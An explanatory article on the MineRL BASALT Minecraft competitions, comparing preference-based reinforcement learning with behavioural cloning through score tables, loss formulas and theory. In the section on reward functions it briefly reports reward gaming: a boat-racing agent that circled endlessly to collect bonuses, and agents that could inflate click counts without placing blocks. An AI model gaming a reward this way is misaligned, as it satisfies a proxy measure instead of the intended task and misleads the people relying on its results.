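# Why preference-based reinforcement learning underperformed behavioural cloning on Minecraft tasks

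## Two ways to teach a Minecraft task that has no score

MineRL BASALT is a research competition in which teams build software agents that play Minecraft. It ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Each agent had to do one of four tasks, such as building a waterfall and framing a scenic view of it. Minecraft awards no points for these tasks, so people watched videos of two agents at a time and picked the better one.

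The BASALT organisers wanted teams to try different ways of learning from human feedback. One was behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns to copy recordings of people doing the task. Another was preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare pairs of attempts, a network learns from their answers to score behaviour, and the agent practises until it scores highly. Researchers had good reasons to expect the second method to improve on the first, but in BASALT it did not.

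Preference-based learning most likely underperformed because it was an extra stage after cloning, could fail in several new ways, and had very little time to improve the agent. An untrained agent spins around at random and gives a judge nothing worth comparing, so a team has to clone first. It then has to run the game for long stretches, collect comparisons, train a network to score behaviour, and train the agent using those scores. The 2021 competition rules, in AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*, allowed four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together.

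The evidence for this answer is thin. The organisers' reports on the two years describe only three entries that set out to use comparisons. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that trained a scoring network, saw no visible improvement in its agent and submitted one trained purely by imitation. The other two entries, from 2022, finished about level with the organisers' cloning baseline (−0.36 and −0.38 against −0.32), according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). Neither report examines the method's steps separately, so any account of which step caused the problem is partly inference.

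### The four tasks

A BASALT agent sees roughly what a player sees on the screen and acts once per environment step, which is one game tick. Minecraft normally runs at 20 ticks a second. The table gives the tasks and limits of the 2022 edition, with starting items from the MineRL documentation. The last column gives the average length of a human attempt in the nearly 14,000 recordings that *BEDD* describes (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

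| Task | Start | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Average human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Plains, no items | Find a natural cave without digging down from the surface, and end the attempt inside it | 3 minutes (3,600 steps) | 60 seconds |
| Make a waterfall | Mountains, with a water bucket, cobblestone and two stone tools | Make a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and end the attempt facing it | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | 84 seconds |
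| Pen animals | A village, with fences, gates and food that attracts animals | Build a pen with a gate next to a house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes (6,000 steps) | 119 seconds |
| Build a village house | A village, with materials for several local styles | Build a house in the village's style in a sensible place, harm nothing, then turn slowly to show it | 12 minutes (14,400 steps) | 391 seconds |

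Minecraft has no camera, so the "picture" of the waterfall is simply what is on the screen when the agent ends the attempt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would start from a reward function, a program that gives a number to each moment of play. Training then adjusts the policy, the part of the agent that chooses an action from what the agent sees, to collect as much reward as possible. For the waterfall task, the reward function would have to distinguish a waterfall the agent made from one already in the landscape, and then rank views by beauty. For the house task, it would have to detect harm to the village. The task description lists damaged farms, attacks on villagers and animals taken from existing pens, but only as examples.

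In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues use a cruder measure, counting right-clicks as a stand-in for blocks placed. They find that house-building takes the most, at around 180 per attempt. They suggest watching such counts during training but warn against using them as a reward, because an agent can easily exploit them, for example by clicking without placing blocks.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to how training uses a reward function. Training treats the function as definitive in every situation that can come up, including those its designer never thought of. In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to raise its score by circling forever to collect bonus items, and never finished the race.

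The organisers chose the tasks with this in mind. Rohin Shah, who led the team, reasoned that anything able to grade agents automatically could also serve as a reward function, so the tasks had to be ones that only people could grade. Handwritten rewards were still allowed, but in the forum discussion of *BASALT*, an organiser explained that teams would have to compute them from the screen image, without access to the simulator's internal record of the world, and predicted poor results without a huge amount of work. The organisers had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that seemed solvable with handwritten rewards or rules of thumb. Human judges therefore compared agents head to head, and the organisers used their many verdicts to calculate a TrueSkill score for each agent.

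### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a person playing the task, with the screen image and the player's action at every tick. For each tick, the policy predicts the player's next action from what the player had seen so far. It assigns a probability to every possible action, and training raises the probability of the one the player took.

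Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, write the quantity to minimise for one trajectory, meaning the sequence of images and actions from one attempt, as

loss = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the image at step t, aₜ is the human's action at that step, and π is the probability that the policy gives to that action, given the images so far. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the human's actions. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave the human's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so training corrects the policy most strongly where it gave the human's action a very low probability.

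Baker and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to about 70,000 hours of online video. The video had no record of the keys pressed, so a second network first had to infer the actions. The resulting policy, VPT, was the basis of the cloning baseline that teams received in 2022. BASALT's demonstrations include the real actions, so the formula applies to them directly.

The cloning formula contains no term for the task. Making a waterfall affects it only through the ticks in which someone pours water, and nearly all of the about 1,700 ticks in an 84-second attempt are spent on something else. However, cloning trains entirely on stored recordings, with no new play. Partly for that reason, Shah put the training time of the 2021 baseline at a couple of hours on a single graphics processor, and guessed that an imitation method that does need new play would take a day or two.

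### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning starts with comparisons, which are judgements of which of two trajectories, or two clips (short pieces of a trajectory), is better. It uses them to train a reward model, a network that gives behaviour a numerical score. It then trains a policy by trial and error to score highly on the reward model.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that the BASALT teams built on. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, put demonstrations in front of it. In outline, the combined procedure goes like this:

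1. Clone the demonstrations to get a first policy.
2. Run the policy in the game and store the trajectories.
3. Cut pairs of clips from them, each one or two seconds long, and ask a person which is better. The person may also call them equal, or say that the two cannot be compared, in which case the pair drops out.
4. Fit the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. Train the policy in the game, with the reward model supplying the score that the game lacks.
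6. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

Returning to step 2 is essential because, as the policy changes, it reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, where the reward model's scores are guesses. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the resulting policies sometimes behaved bizarrely.

A rule can also replace the person, for example by labelling every human clip as better than every agent clip. Such automatic labels take no human time, but they contain no more knowledge of the task than the rule does. The 2021 team that gave up on its reward model had used only automatic labels because it was short of time.

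Step 4 needs a way to get from "A is better than B" to numbers, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the sum of the reward model's scores over all the frames of clip A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

When two clips have equal totals, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as clip A's total grows relative to the other's. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

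Suppose clip A shows the agent emptying its bucket over a ledge and clip B shows it walking across grass. The reward model gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a predicted chance of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, that a person prefers A. Training uses the same kind of loss as cloning, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap slightly. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows the gap about four and a half times as strongly. Christiano and colleagues allow for careless judges by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 82% to 79%.

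The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 10 to both doesn't change any prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and Ibarz and colleagues have to rescale them regularly to keep the policy's training stable. A single answer also gives information only about the two totals, so the model needs many other comparisons to learn which frames of clip A earned the credit.

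### Why comparisons looked promising

One argument for learning from preferences, made by Ibarz and colleagues, is that a demonstrator has to know how to perform the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise a good result. Some behaviour is beyond any human demonstrator. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

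This matters less in Minecraft, where people can do all four tasks. Players in the BEDD recordings deliberately ended between 92% and 98% of their attempts, depending on the task, rather than dying or running out of time. Counting all of those attempts as successes is generous, but it wasn't difficult to find people who could demonstrate the tasks.

The second argument is that imitation limits how good an agent can get. A policy that copies people well ends up about as good as they are, and Ibarz and colleagues hold that it cannot get much better. A policy trained on a reward doesn't have this limit, and their agents beat imitation on most of the nine Atari games they tried and outplayed the human on two. The limit probably didn't matter in BASALT, though, because the best agent of 2022 was still far below human level, with an average score of 0.73 against 2.17 and 2.43 for two expert players.

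The better argument for comparisons in Minecraft is that people judge the results of the agent's own attempts, including its mistakes. Shah and colleagues noticed in 2021 that their cloned waterfall agent stood near waterfalls but did not usually make one. That omission barely changes the cloning loss, but a person comparing an attempt that made a waterfall with one that didn't would readily prefer the first. The competition's judges also ranked agents by comparing them, so training on a reward model that predicted their answers well would push the agent towards what decided the competition.

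On the AIcrowd page, the organisers told teams that "a lot of work" suggested comparisons could improve on a cloned baseline if the agent had first learned from demonstrations. One precedent Shah and colleagues cite is text summarisation, where imitating human summaries and then learning from comparisons between summaries had produced strong results.

### What the loop needs that cloning does not

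Cloning trains a policy on the demonstrations in a single run. Baker and colleagues stress that the model never has to play during training, so it cannot get stuck for lack of exploration. The preference-based loop needs new experience in the game, people's preferences, a reward model, and a search for a policy that scores well on that model. Each of these can fail even when the others work.

In the waterfall task, if the cloned policy never empties its bucket, no clip shows a waterfall the agent made, so no judge can prefer one. Ibarz and colleagues list this among the basic weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone, since comparing similar clips gives the agent little information. Even when the agent's play varies, both clips in a pair may show two seconds of walking, and the judge can only call a draw. Good answers can still produce a reward model that scores something that merely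 accompanies a waterfall, such as the amount of blue on the screen. And even with a sound reward model, the agent may never find by trial and error the sequence that earns the reward: selecting the bucket, aiming, pouring, climbing down and turning round.

A team that runs the loop already has a cloned policy and can submit it if practice makes the agent worse, as the 2021 team did. Merely tying with cloning is therefore a poor result, because the extra steps took computing time and human attention without improving the agent. The result is also hard to diagnose, since an agent that wanders off without making a waterfall looks the same on video whichever step failed.

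## How the preference-based entries scored against imitation in 2021 and 2022

Three entries planned to use preference comparisons, but at most two submitted an agent trained on comparisons for judging. Those two were both from 2022, and they scored below the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline by margins too small to be meaningful.

The organisers supplied the baseline as starter code, and several teams beat it in both years, either by using better imitation methods or by combining imitation with handwritten scripts.

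### How verdicts became scores

In 2021 hired contractors compared pairs of attempts made in the same starting world and chose the better one or called a draw. The organisers fed thousands of these verdicts into TrueSkill, which keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, and the change is larger when the result is surprising or the rating is still uncertain. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues say they preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the older system used in chess, partly because Elo doesn't measure uncertainty.

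Each agent got a separate rating x for each task. To combine the four, the organisers first put them on a common scale:

score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here μ is the average rating on that task and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the agents' ratings were. A score of 0 is therefore average for that year's field. An agent's final result is the average of its four scores.

The "max" stops tiny differences from turning into large ones when all the agents perform alike. For house-building in 2021, the scores that Shah and colleagues report run only from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the formula divided by 1 and left them in TrueSkill points. Dividing by 0.09 would have turned the best agent's 0.18 into about 2. The uncertainty of a single rating was typically about 0.7 points, more than twice the range from best to worst, so the 2021 house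 ranking contains almost no information.

The scores can't be compared between years because they depend on who else took part. A team called KAIROS scored 0.67 in 2021 with scripts and imitation, then −0.36 in 2022 with preference comparisons. This drop can't be attributed to the change of method, because the opponents, the judges and the baseline changed too. The 2022 field also included two expert human players, whose high ratings pushed down everyone else's scores.

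For 2022 the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers needed an approval rate above 99%, more than 10,000 completed jobs and a pass in a short Minecraft quiz. They had to justify every verdict in writing. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers, leaving 3,049 from 65 people. The software chose the pairs of agents that would most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings, and always showed both agents in the same starting world. Each judgement took about five minutes on average, and the whole evaluation cost $14,849.

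### 2021: a reward model that never reached the judges

The table gives the three prize winners of 2021 and the baseline, with scores from Shah and colleagues.

| Entry | Method of the submitted agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Scripts and imitation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| obsidian | Imitation | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
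| NotYourRL | Imitation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

NotYourRL gave up on its reward model and came third, scoring 0.55 with a network it had trained by imitation. Its placing therefore doesn't show that learning from comparisons succeeded. Nobody outside the team scored the version trained on the reward model, so the only evidence against that version is the team's own impression.

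The team had no good way to check this impression. The competition ran a public leaderboard while teams were still working, but it collected too few judgments, and the final ranking was completely different. Shah and colleagues list this among the likely reasons for the low turnout, along with the difficulty of telling whether a change has helped when a task has no score. That difficulty would have been greater than usual for a team trying out a reward model, which had several new components to adjust and could judge each adjustment only by watching videos.

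Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and only about five used a method of their own instead of building on the cloning code. None of the top teams used any of the ten hours of human feedback the rules allowed.

The 2021 results show that imitation could score well above the baseline. The agent from obsidian learned only from the demonstrations and its own practice in the game, with no extra labels, and finished 0.82 above the baseline. The organisers considered the gap between the top three and everyone else large, but thought the differences among the top three were small enough that a second round of judging might reorder them.

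### 2022: level with the baseline

In 2022 every team could start from VPT, so even weak entries could walk around and explore. The table lists the relevant entries with scores from Milani and colleagues.

| Entry | Method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | Human | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Expert player 1 | Human | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
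| GoUp | Scripts and imitation | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Imitation by searching the recordings | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Modified behavioural cloning | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and comparisons | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Comparisons intended | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
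| Random agent | Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The paper's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but its four task scores average 0.73, which is also the figure in the BEDD paper. According to a separate table of participation figures, 11 teams scored higher than the baselines. The leaderboard lists 11 teams, but three of them, including KAIROS and KABasalt, averaged lower than the cloning baseline.

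KAIROS did slightly better than the baseline on caves (by 0.08) and houses (by 0.06). It did slightly worse on waterfalls (by 0.09) and clearly worse on animal pens (by 0.22). KABasalt beat the baseline by 0.11 on houses, tied with it on waterfalls, and lost by 0.14 on caves and 0.22 on pens.

The two entries don't count equally as evidence. KAIROS collected people's preferences between videos of its agent and used them in training, alongside an imitation method. Milani and colleagues write that KABasalt "aimed for" a reward model based on preferences, and they describe its main contribution as the software that connected VPT to existing training libraries. They do not say whether the agent it submitted had learned from preferences. If it hadn't, its −0.38 is another imitation score, and KAIROS is the only preference-trained agent the judges ever rated.

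### Whether gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 mean anything

The average scores of KAIROS and KABasalt almost certainly don't differ significantly from the baseline's. KAIROS's gaps to the baseline on the four tasks were +0.08, −0.09, −0.22 and +0.06. They average −0.04, but vary so much between tasks that the standard error of the average is about 0.07. KABasalt's average gap is −0.06, also with a standard error of about 0.07. Four tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but both average gaps are smaller than their standard errors.

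The gap of 0.04 on the normalised scale is also probably smaller than the uncertainty in the ratings. If a 2022 rating was as uncertain as a typical one from 2021, about 0.7 TrueSkill points, and the errors on the four tasks were independent, the difference between two agents' average ratings would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. A gap of 0.04 would be that large only if σ were about 12 points, and in 2021 σ was below 1 on three of the four tasks. The 2022 field was more varied because it included experts and an agent that acted at random, but probably not varied enough to raise σ to 12.

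TrueSkill's uncertainty also doesn't account for an agent's luck in the few worlds where it was tested. The organisers ran the agents on ten starting worlds per task, and an agent appeared in about 90 judged pairs per task on average, so the judges watched the same few recordings repeatedly. More verdicts make it clearer which of those recordings people prefer, but they can't correct for an agent that happened to start near a cave, or got stuck in a river, in two of its ten worlds.

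Many verdicts were draws. Milani and colleagues put the share at 80% in 2021. In 2022 it was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls, and 44% for both pens and houses. In the rating system, a draw is evidence that two agents are close, but it doesn't help determine which is ahead, so the organisers collected extra verdicts for pens and houses. The pen task, where KAIROS and KABasalt both had their largest deficit, also had the highest share of draws.

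Draws may have fallen from 80% because some agents improved and became easier to tell apart. The organisers do report better performance in 2022, but they caution that the change of judges may explain the fall. The mix of players being compared could also explain part of it, since a pair that includes an expert player or a random agent is usually easy to judge. Two middling agents that both wandered about without building a pen would have drawn more often than the overall figures suggest.

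Comparisons may have slightly helped or hurt KAIROS's agent relative to the baseline, since noise in the scores could hide a small difference. A large benefit is much less likely, because the same judging showed clear gaps of 1.05 between GoUp and the baseline and 1.03 between the baseline and the random agent.

### The gap to better imitation

The preference-based entries scored well below imitation methods that were stronger than the baseline. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its current situation and copied what the person did next. The voggite team modified cloning to give more weight to rare but important actions, and added handwritten rules for what should follow them. Both teams outscored KAIROS and KABasalt on all four tasks. UniTeam's average lead over KAIROS was 0.49, more than three times its standard error, calculated from the task gaps as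 before.

This is stronger evidence than the near-tie with the baseline because it doesn't depend on a few hundredths of a point, but it still compares teams as well as methods. UniTeam may have had more time or made better engineering choices, and much of KABasalt's effort went into making incompatible software work together. A fair test would have required KAIROS to submit two agents that differed only in whether they had learned from comparisons.

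These entries did better in the organisers' research prizes than on the leaderboard. NotYourRL won the 2021 prize for creative research, and both KAIROS and KABasalt won research prizes in 2022. Milani and colleagues use KAIROS to illustrate how a team can follow the intended research direction closely and still rank low, which they describe as a problem in running such competitions.

### What scripts achieved

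The winners in both years divided each task into stages and wrote much of the behaviour by hand. The organiser who predicted poor results from handwritten rewards had also predicted poor results from handwritten rules, unless a team spent more time on the rules than it would have needed to train an agent from demonstrations.

KAIROS won in 2021 with a state machine, a program that moves from one stage to the next when certain conditions hold. A network classified what was on the screen into twelve classes, such as caves, mountains, animals and water. The team trained it on about 82,000 human-labelled images. A second component estimated the agent's position from its walking speed and past actions. The agent learned to navigate by imitation, using only the movement actions from the demonstrations. Scripts controlled the rest of the agent's behaviour. In the cave task, for example, a script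 ended the attempt once the network detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

The waterfall task decided the result. KAIROS scored 2.81 on it but averaged −0.05 on the other three tasks, where obsidian averaged 0.74 and NotYourRL 0.69. Making a waterfall suits a script well because, once the agent is standing in a good place, the remaining steps are much the same every time.

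GoUp used the same general approach in 2022 but had a stronger starting point, a version of VPT trained further on the cave demonstrations, which moved the agent around. Separate networks, trained on about 26,000 labelled images, recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts then built pillars, walls and doors using fixed routines. GoUp scored 1.11 on houses, where no other team got above 0.04. Milani and colleagues report that it led on every task except caves, where UniTeam beat it. Scripts help less with that task because finding a cave involves little construction.

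The organiser's prediction was therefore wrong about the ranking. Heavily scripted agents beat every entry that relied mainly on learning, though KAIROS's lead in 2021 was small enough that chance could explain it. The prediction also allowed for teams that put in a great deal of work, and both winners did, building networks and scripts for particular tasks. They also used plenty of human judgement beyond the demonstrations, but people gave it by labelling what was on the screen in single images to train the networks, rather than by comparing attempts.

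The scripts still fell well short of solving the tasks. GoUp's average of 0.73 is less than halfway from the baseline to the weaker of the two experts. In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues also analyse judges' answers to more specific questions about each pair, and none of the agents they examined outperformed the humans on any of them. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate close to the human players', but it did much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. Those are matters of taste that are hard to script, and they are where comparisons should have helped most.

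## Cloning the demonstrations: what it achieves and where it fails

Cloning is the first step, and the later steps have to improve on its result. In 2022 most of the work for this step was already done, because the organisers gave every team VPT and a large set of recordings.

### The recordings

In 2021, teams received 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, according to AIcrowd. If these took about as long as the later recordings, they add up to 7 to 15 hours of play, close to the 10 hours of human feedback the rules allowed.

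The 2022 set was much larger. Milani and colleagues put it at over 600 hours in their report on the competition, but the version they later released as BEDD has 361 hours, or 26 million image-action pairs from 13,928 videos. The lower figure is safer because 26 million pairs at 20 per second come to about 361 hours.

OpenAI sponsored the recordings. The BEDD paper reports that 20 contractors played for $20 an hour within a budget of $10,000, and that three of the organisers recorded some more. Teams got these recordings for free, but a team that wanted comparisons had to write an interface to collect them, wait for people to answer, and stay within ten hours.

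Nobody equalised the human labour behind the two methods. Teams that used comparisons also got the demonstrations, so they weren't short of human input overall. But the 2022 results only cover adding a few hours of comparisons to hundreds of hours of demonstrations. We can't infer from them what 361 hours of comparisons would have achieved, or how well cloning would have done with ten hours of recordings.

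In 67 of the cave recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring instead of ending the attempt. Milani and colleagues think such flawed recordings are too rare to affect training. They are probably right, but even in a good recording the player presses the key that ends the attempt only once, so an agent has few examples to learn from.

### What VPT added

Baker and colleagues inferred the missing actions for VPT with a network called an inverse dynamics model. This is easier than cloning because the network's input includes later frames. If the view rises in the next frame, the player must have jumped, whereas a policy has to predict the jump before it happens.

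The inverse dynamics model learned from 1,962 hours of contractors' play, with every action recorded. It correctly identified 90.6% of keypresses in recordings outside its training data. Baker and colleagues selected VPT's 70,000 hours of video from about 270,000. Cloning the behaviour in those videos took nine days on 720 graphics processors, which no BASALT team could have afforded.

The resulting policy could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the human contractors made 5.44.

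Baker and colleagues then cloned two narrower sets of data, starting from the trained policy. A set of videos about the first minutes of a new game raised the number of crafting tables 2.5-fold but produced no new skills. Recordings of contractors building a basic house in ten minutes raised it 213-fold, and the agent began to make wooden and stone tools. If both figures share a baseline, the second agent made about 40 tables an hour, far more than the contractors did in ordinary play. These counts therefore show that further cloning can change what an agent does very strongly, but they are a poor measure of how well it plays. (Reinforcement learning with a handwritten reward later took VPT as far as diamond tools.)

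The 2022 baseline applied the same method to the BASALT recordings. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy of this kind found a cave in 27% of attempts and never completed any of the other three tasks, while people succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on every task. KAIROS's agent, which had also learned from comparisons, got the same four scores as the cloned policy.

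The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests eleven attempts per task, so 27% probably means three caves in eleven attempts. An agent that could make a waterfall one time in five would still fail all eleven attempts about 9% of the time. Even so, cloning clearly left plenty of room for a second stage to improve on it.

### How cloned agents go wrong

The cloning loss explains why the 2021 waterfall agent seldom poured any water. Suppose a recording has 1,700 ticks and the player pours on one of them. Raising the policy's probability for that action from 1% to 50% lowers the total loss by 3.9. Raising its probability for the player's action on the remaining ticks from 90% to 91% lowers it by about 19. Predicting walking slightly better therefore reduces the loss nearly five times as much as learning to pour.

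Ending the attempt is just as rare, but agents tended to do it too early. If a policy gives the ending action even a one-in-a-thousand probability at every tick, an agent that samples its actions from those probabilities has a 39% chance of ending the attempt within 25 seconds.

Idle ticks, recorded whenever people pause to think, cause a different problem. If an agent stands still and nothing around it moves, its next image is the same as the last, and a policy without memory will make the same prediction again. If the most likely action is to do nothing, the agent can get stuck. Both obsidian in 2021 and the organisers' later BEDD code removed idle actions from the recordings before training.

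Lack of memory also hurt the 2021 baseline's performance. The baseline chose each action from the current image alone, so it couldn't distinguish a waterfall it had made from one that was already there. VPT does have memory, which *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024) describes as four processing blocks that each store the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. This helps, but 6.4 seconds is short compared with a five-minute attempt.

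Finally, a cloned agent can drift into situations that no demonstrator met. If it falls into a pit that a competent player would have avoided, the recordings contain few examples of how to get out. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it further from the data. Ryu and colleagues blame this drift for the failures of cloning, UniTeam and KAIROS on tasks with several steps, such as the waterfall.

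### Fixes that stayed within imitation

The obsidian team used IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a Q-value for each action, meaning an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent favours actions with high Q-values. Nobody supplies a reward, but the Q-values imply one:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Training therefore links each action to what happens next, which the cloning loss does not. The agent also practised in the game, so the team gave up cloning's advantage of never having to run the game.

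The team also gave its agent a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Shah and colleagues report that this let the agent stay near the waterfall it had made and end the attempt there instead of wandering off, which they call a significant difference between success and failure on the task. To stop the agent ending too early, the team allowed the ending action only when its probability passed a threshold. Nobody tested these changes separately, so it isn't clear how much of the agent's lead over the baseline came from IQ-Learn and how much from the recurrent network.

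The extra weight that voggite gave to rare actions in 2022 is a factor w in the cloning loss:

loss = − Σₜ w(aₜ) log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The weight w is larger for actions that appear less often. As a side effect, the best policy under this loss no longer takes each action as often as people do. If people pour on 0.5% of the ticks they spend on a ledge and pouring has a weight of 100, the policy will pour on about 33% of those ticks. That may be fine for an agent that otherwise never pours, but the same weight on the ending action would be disastrous.

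One of the team's handwritten rules told the agent to start climbing down and take the picture once it had poured the water. To make experiments quicker, the team ran VPT over all the recordings once, stored its outputs, and trained only a small policy on those outputs. The organisers' BEDD code takes a similar approach because VPT's size makes the whole network hard to retrain.

UniTeam trained no new policy. Its agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its current situation and copied the player's actions from there. It measured similarity by using VPT to turn each situation into a list of numbers. The agent searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if its situation and the recorded one had become too different. Frequent searches should limit drift, as long as the recordings contain something similar to the agent's new situation.

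Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, found that their method of searching recorded demonstrations performed about as well as trained models and could switch tasks by switching recordings. In tests by Ryu and colleagues, UniTeam's agent found caves in 64% of attempts, against 27% for cloning. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck, but the competition's judges also preferred UniTeam's agent on caves. The agent never made a waterfall in Ryu and colleagues' tests.

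### Whether errors must grow with the length of a task

A well-known theoretical argument bounds the loss from drift. If a policy has a small probability ε of choosing a wrong action at each of H steps, the chance that it makes at least one mistake is up to Hε, and after that it may not recover for the rest of the attempt. If each step can earn one point, the expected loss is up to H²ε, so the policy could lose a hundred times as many points on a task ten times as long.

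Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that this is too pessimistic for the logarithmic loss, which is the one VPT uses. Assume that the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and R, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward the cloned policy earns on average than the demonstrator, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. (For neural networks, a different measure of complexity replaces |Π|.) Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. The task length H doesn't appear in the bound, so a longer task leaves it unchanged if R and |Π| stay the same.

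The proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. If the demonstrator and the policy choose actions side by side, they face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them controls the game. If that chance is low on the recordings, it is also low when the agent plays. A low logarithmic loss keeps the chance low because the loss is summed over the whole trajectory.

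BASALT meets some of the assumptions. A single network acts at every step, so |Π| doesn't grow with the length of the task, and judges give one verdict on a whole attempt, so R can be 1. But more than twenty people recorded the demonstrations, and they surely didn't all act alike. For varied demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound, under which halving the error can take four times as many recordings.

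The more doubtful assumption is that some policy in Π behaves exactly like the demonstrators. The 2021 baseline had no memory, so it couldn't copy people who remembered what they had built. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no policy in Π matches the demonstrator, errors can grow with the number of steps, H. In its examples, the best available policy differs from the demonstrator by ε², but the cloned policy differs by about Hε². With 1,700 steps, a difference of 0.0001 becomes roughly 0.17, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that no loss made up of separate terms for each step can avoid this in general, even if a person keeps correcting the agent while it plays.

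The result also depends on the agent choosing from discrete actions, such as keypresses. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with episode length when actions are continuous, as a robot's movements are, and the policies are simple. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the measure of error used by Foster and colleagues is infeasible to control in that setting. This matters less for the 2021 baseline, which turned mouse movements into a few discrete choices.

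A long task therefore does not by itself make cloning fail. Better memory, a more capable network and more recordings could reduce drift without preference comparisons. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, asking the demonstrator for help while the agent plays gives no general advantage.

Foster and colleagues do find exceptions, and one is relevant to comparisons. In an example they construct, an agent learns far faster if someone tells it how much worse each possible action is than the demonstrator's. This feedback only helps in situations the agent reaches in its own play, and adding it to the recordings doesn't help. A comparison between two of the agent's attempts is a much cruder form of the same feedback. The example gives some theoretical support for adding a stage after cloning, though they admit that such examples are somewhat contrived.

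### What a cloned agent cannot learn from its own attempts

Running a cloned agent for another hundred hours produces no data that cloning can use, because the new trajectories contain the agent's actions, not a person's. Copying them would only reinforce the agent's existing habits, including walking past good ledges with a full bucket.

Other forms of imitation can learn from failed attempts. Ryu and colleagues' system, Mirror, uses a video model to generate the next frames of a good attempt and a second network to choose actions that produce them. The second network learns from the agent's own play, where even a failed attempt shows what each key does. After five hours of game time, Mirror found caves in 82% of attempts and made waterfalls in 36%, without comparisons or recorded human actions, but it never built a pen or a house. Its own play improves its control of the game, but it learns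 what a good attempt looks like entirely from human videos.

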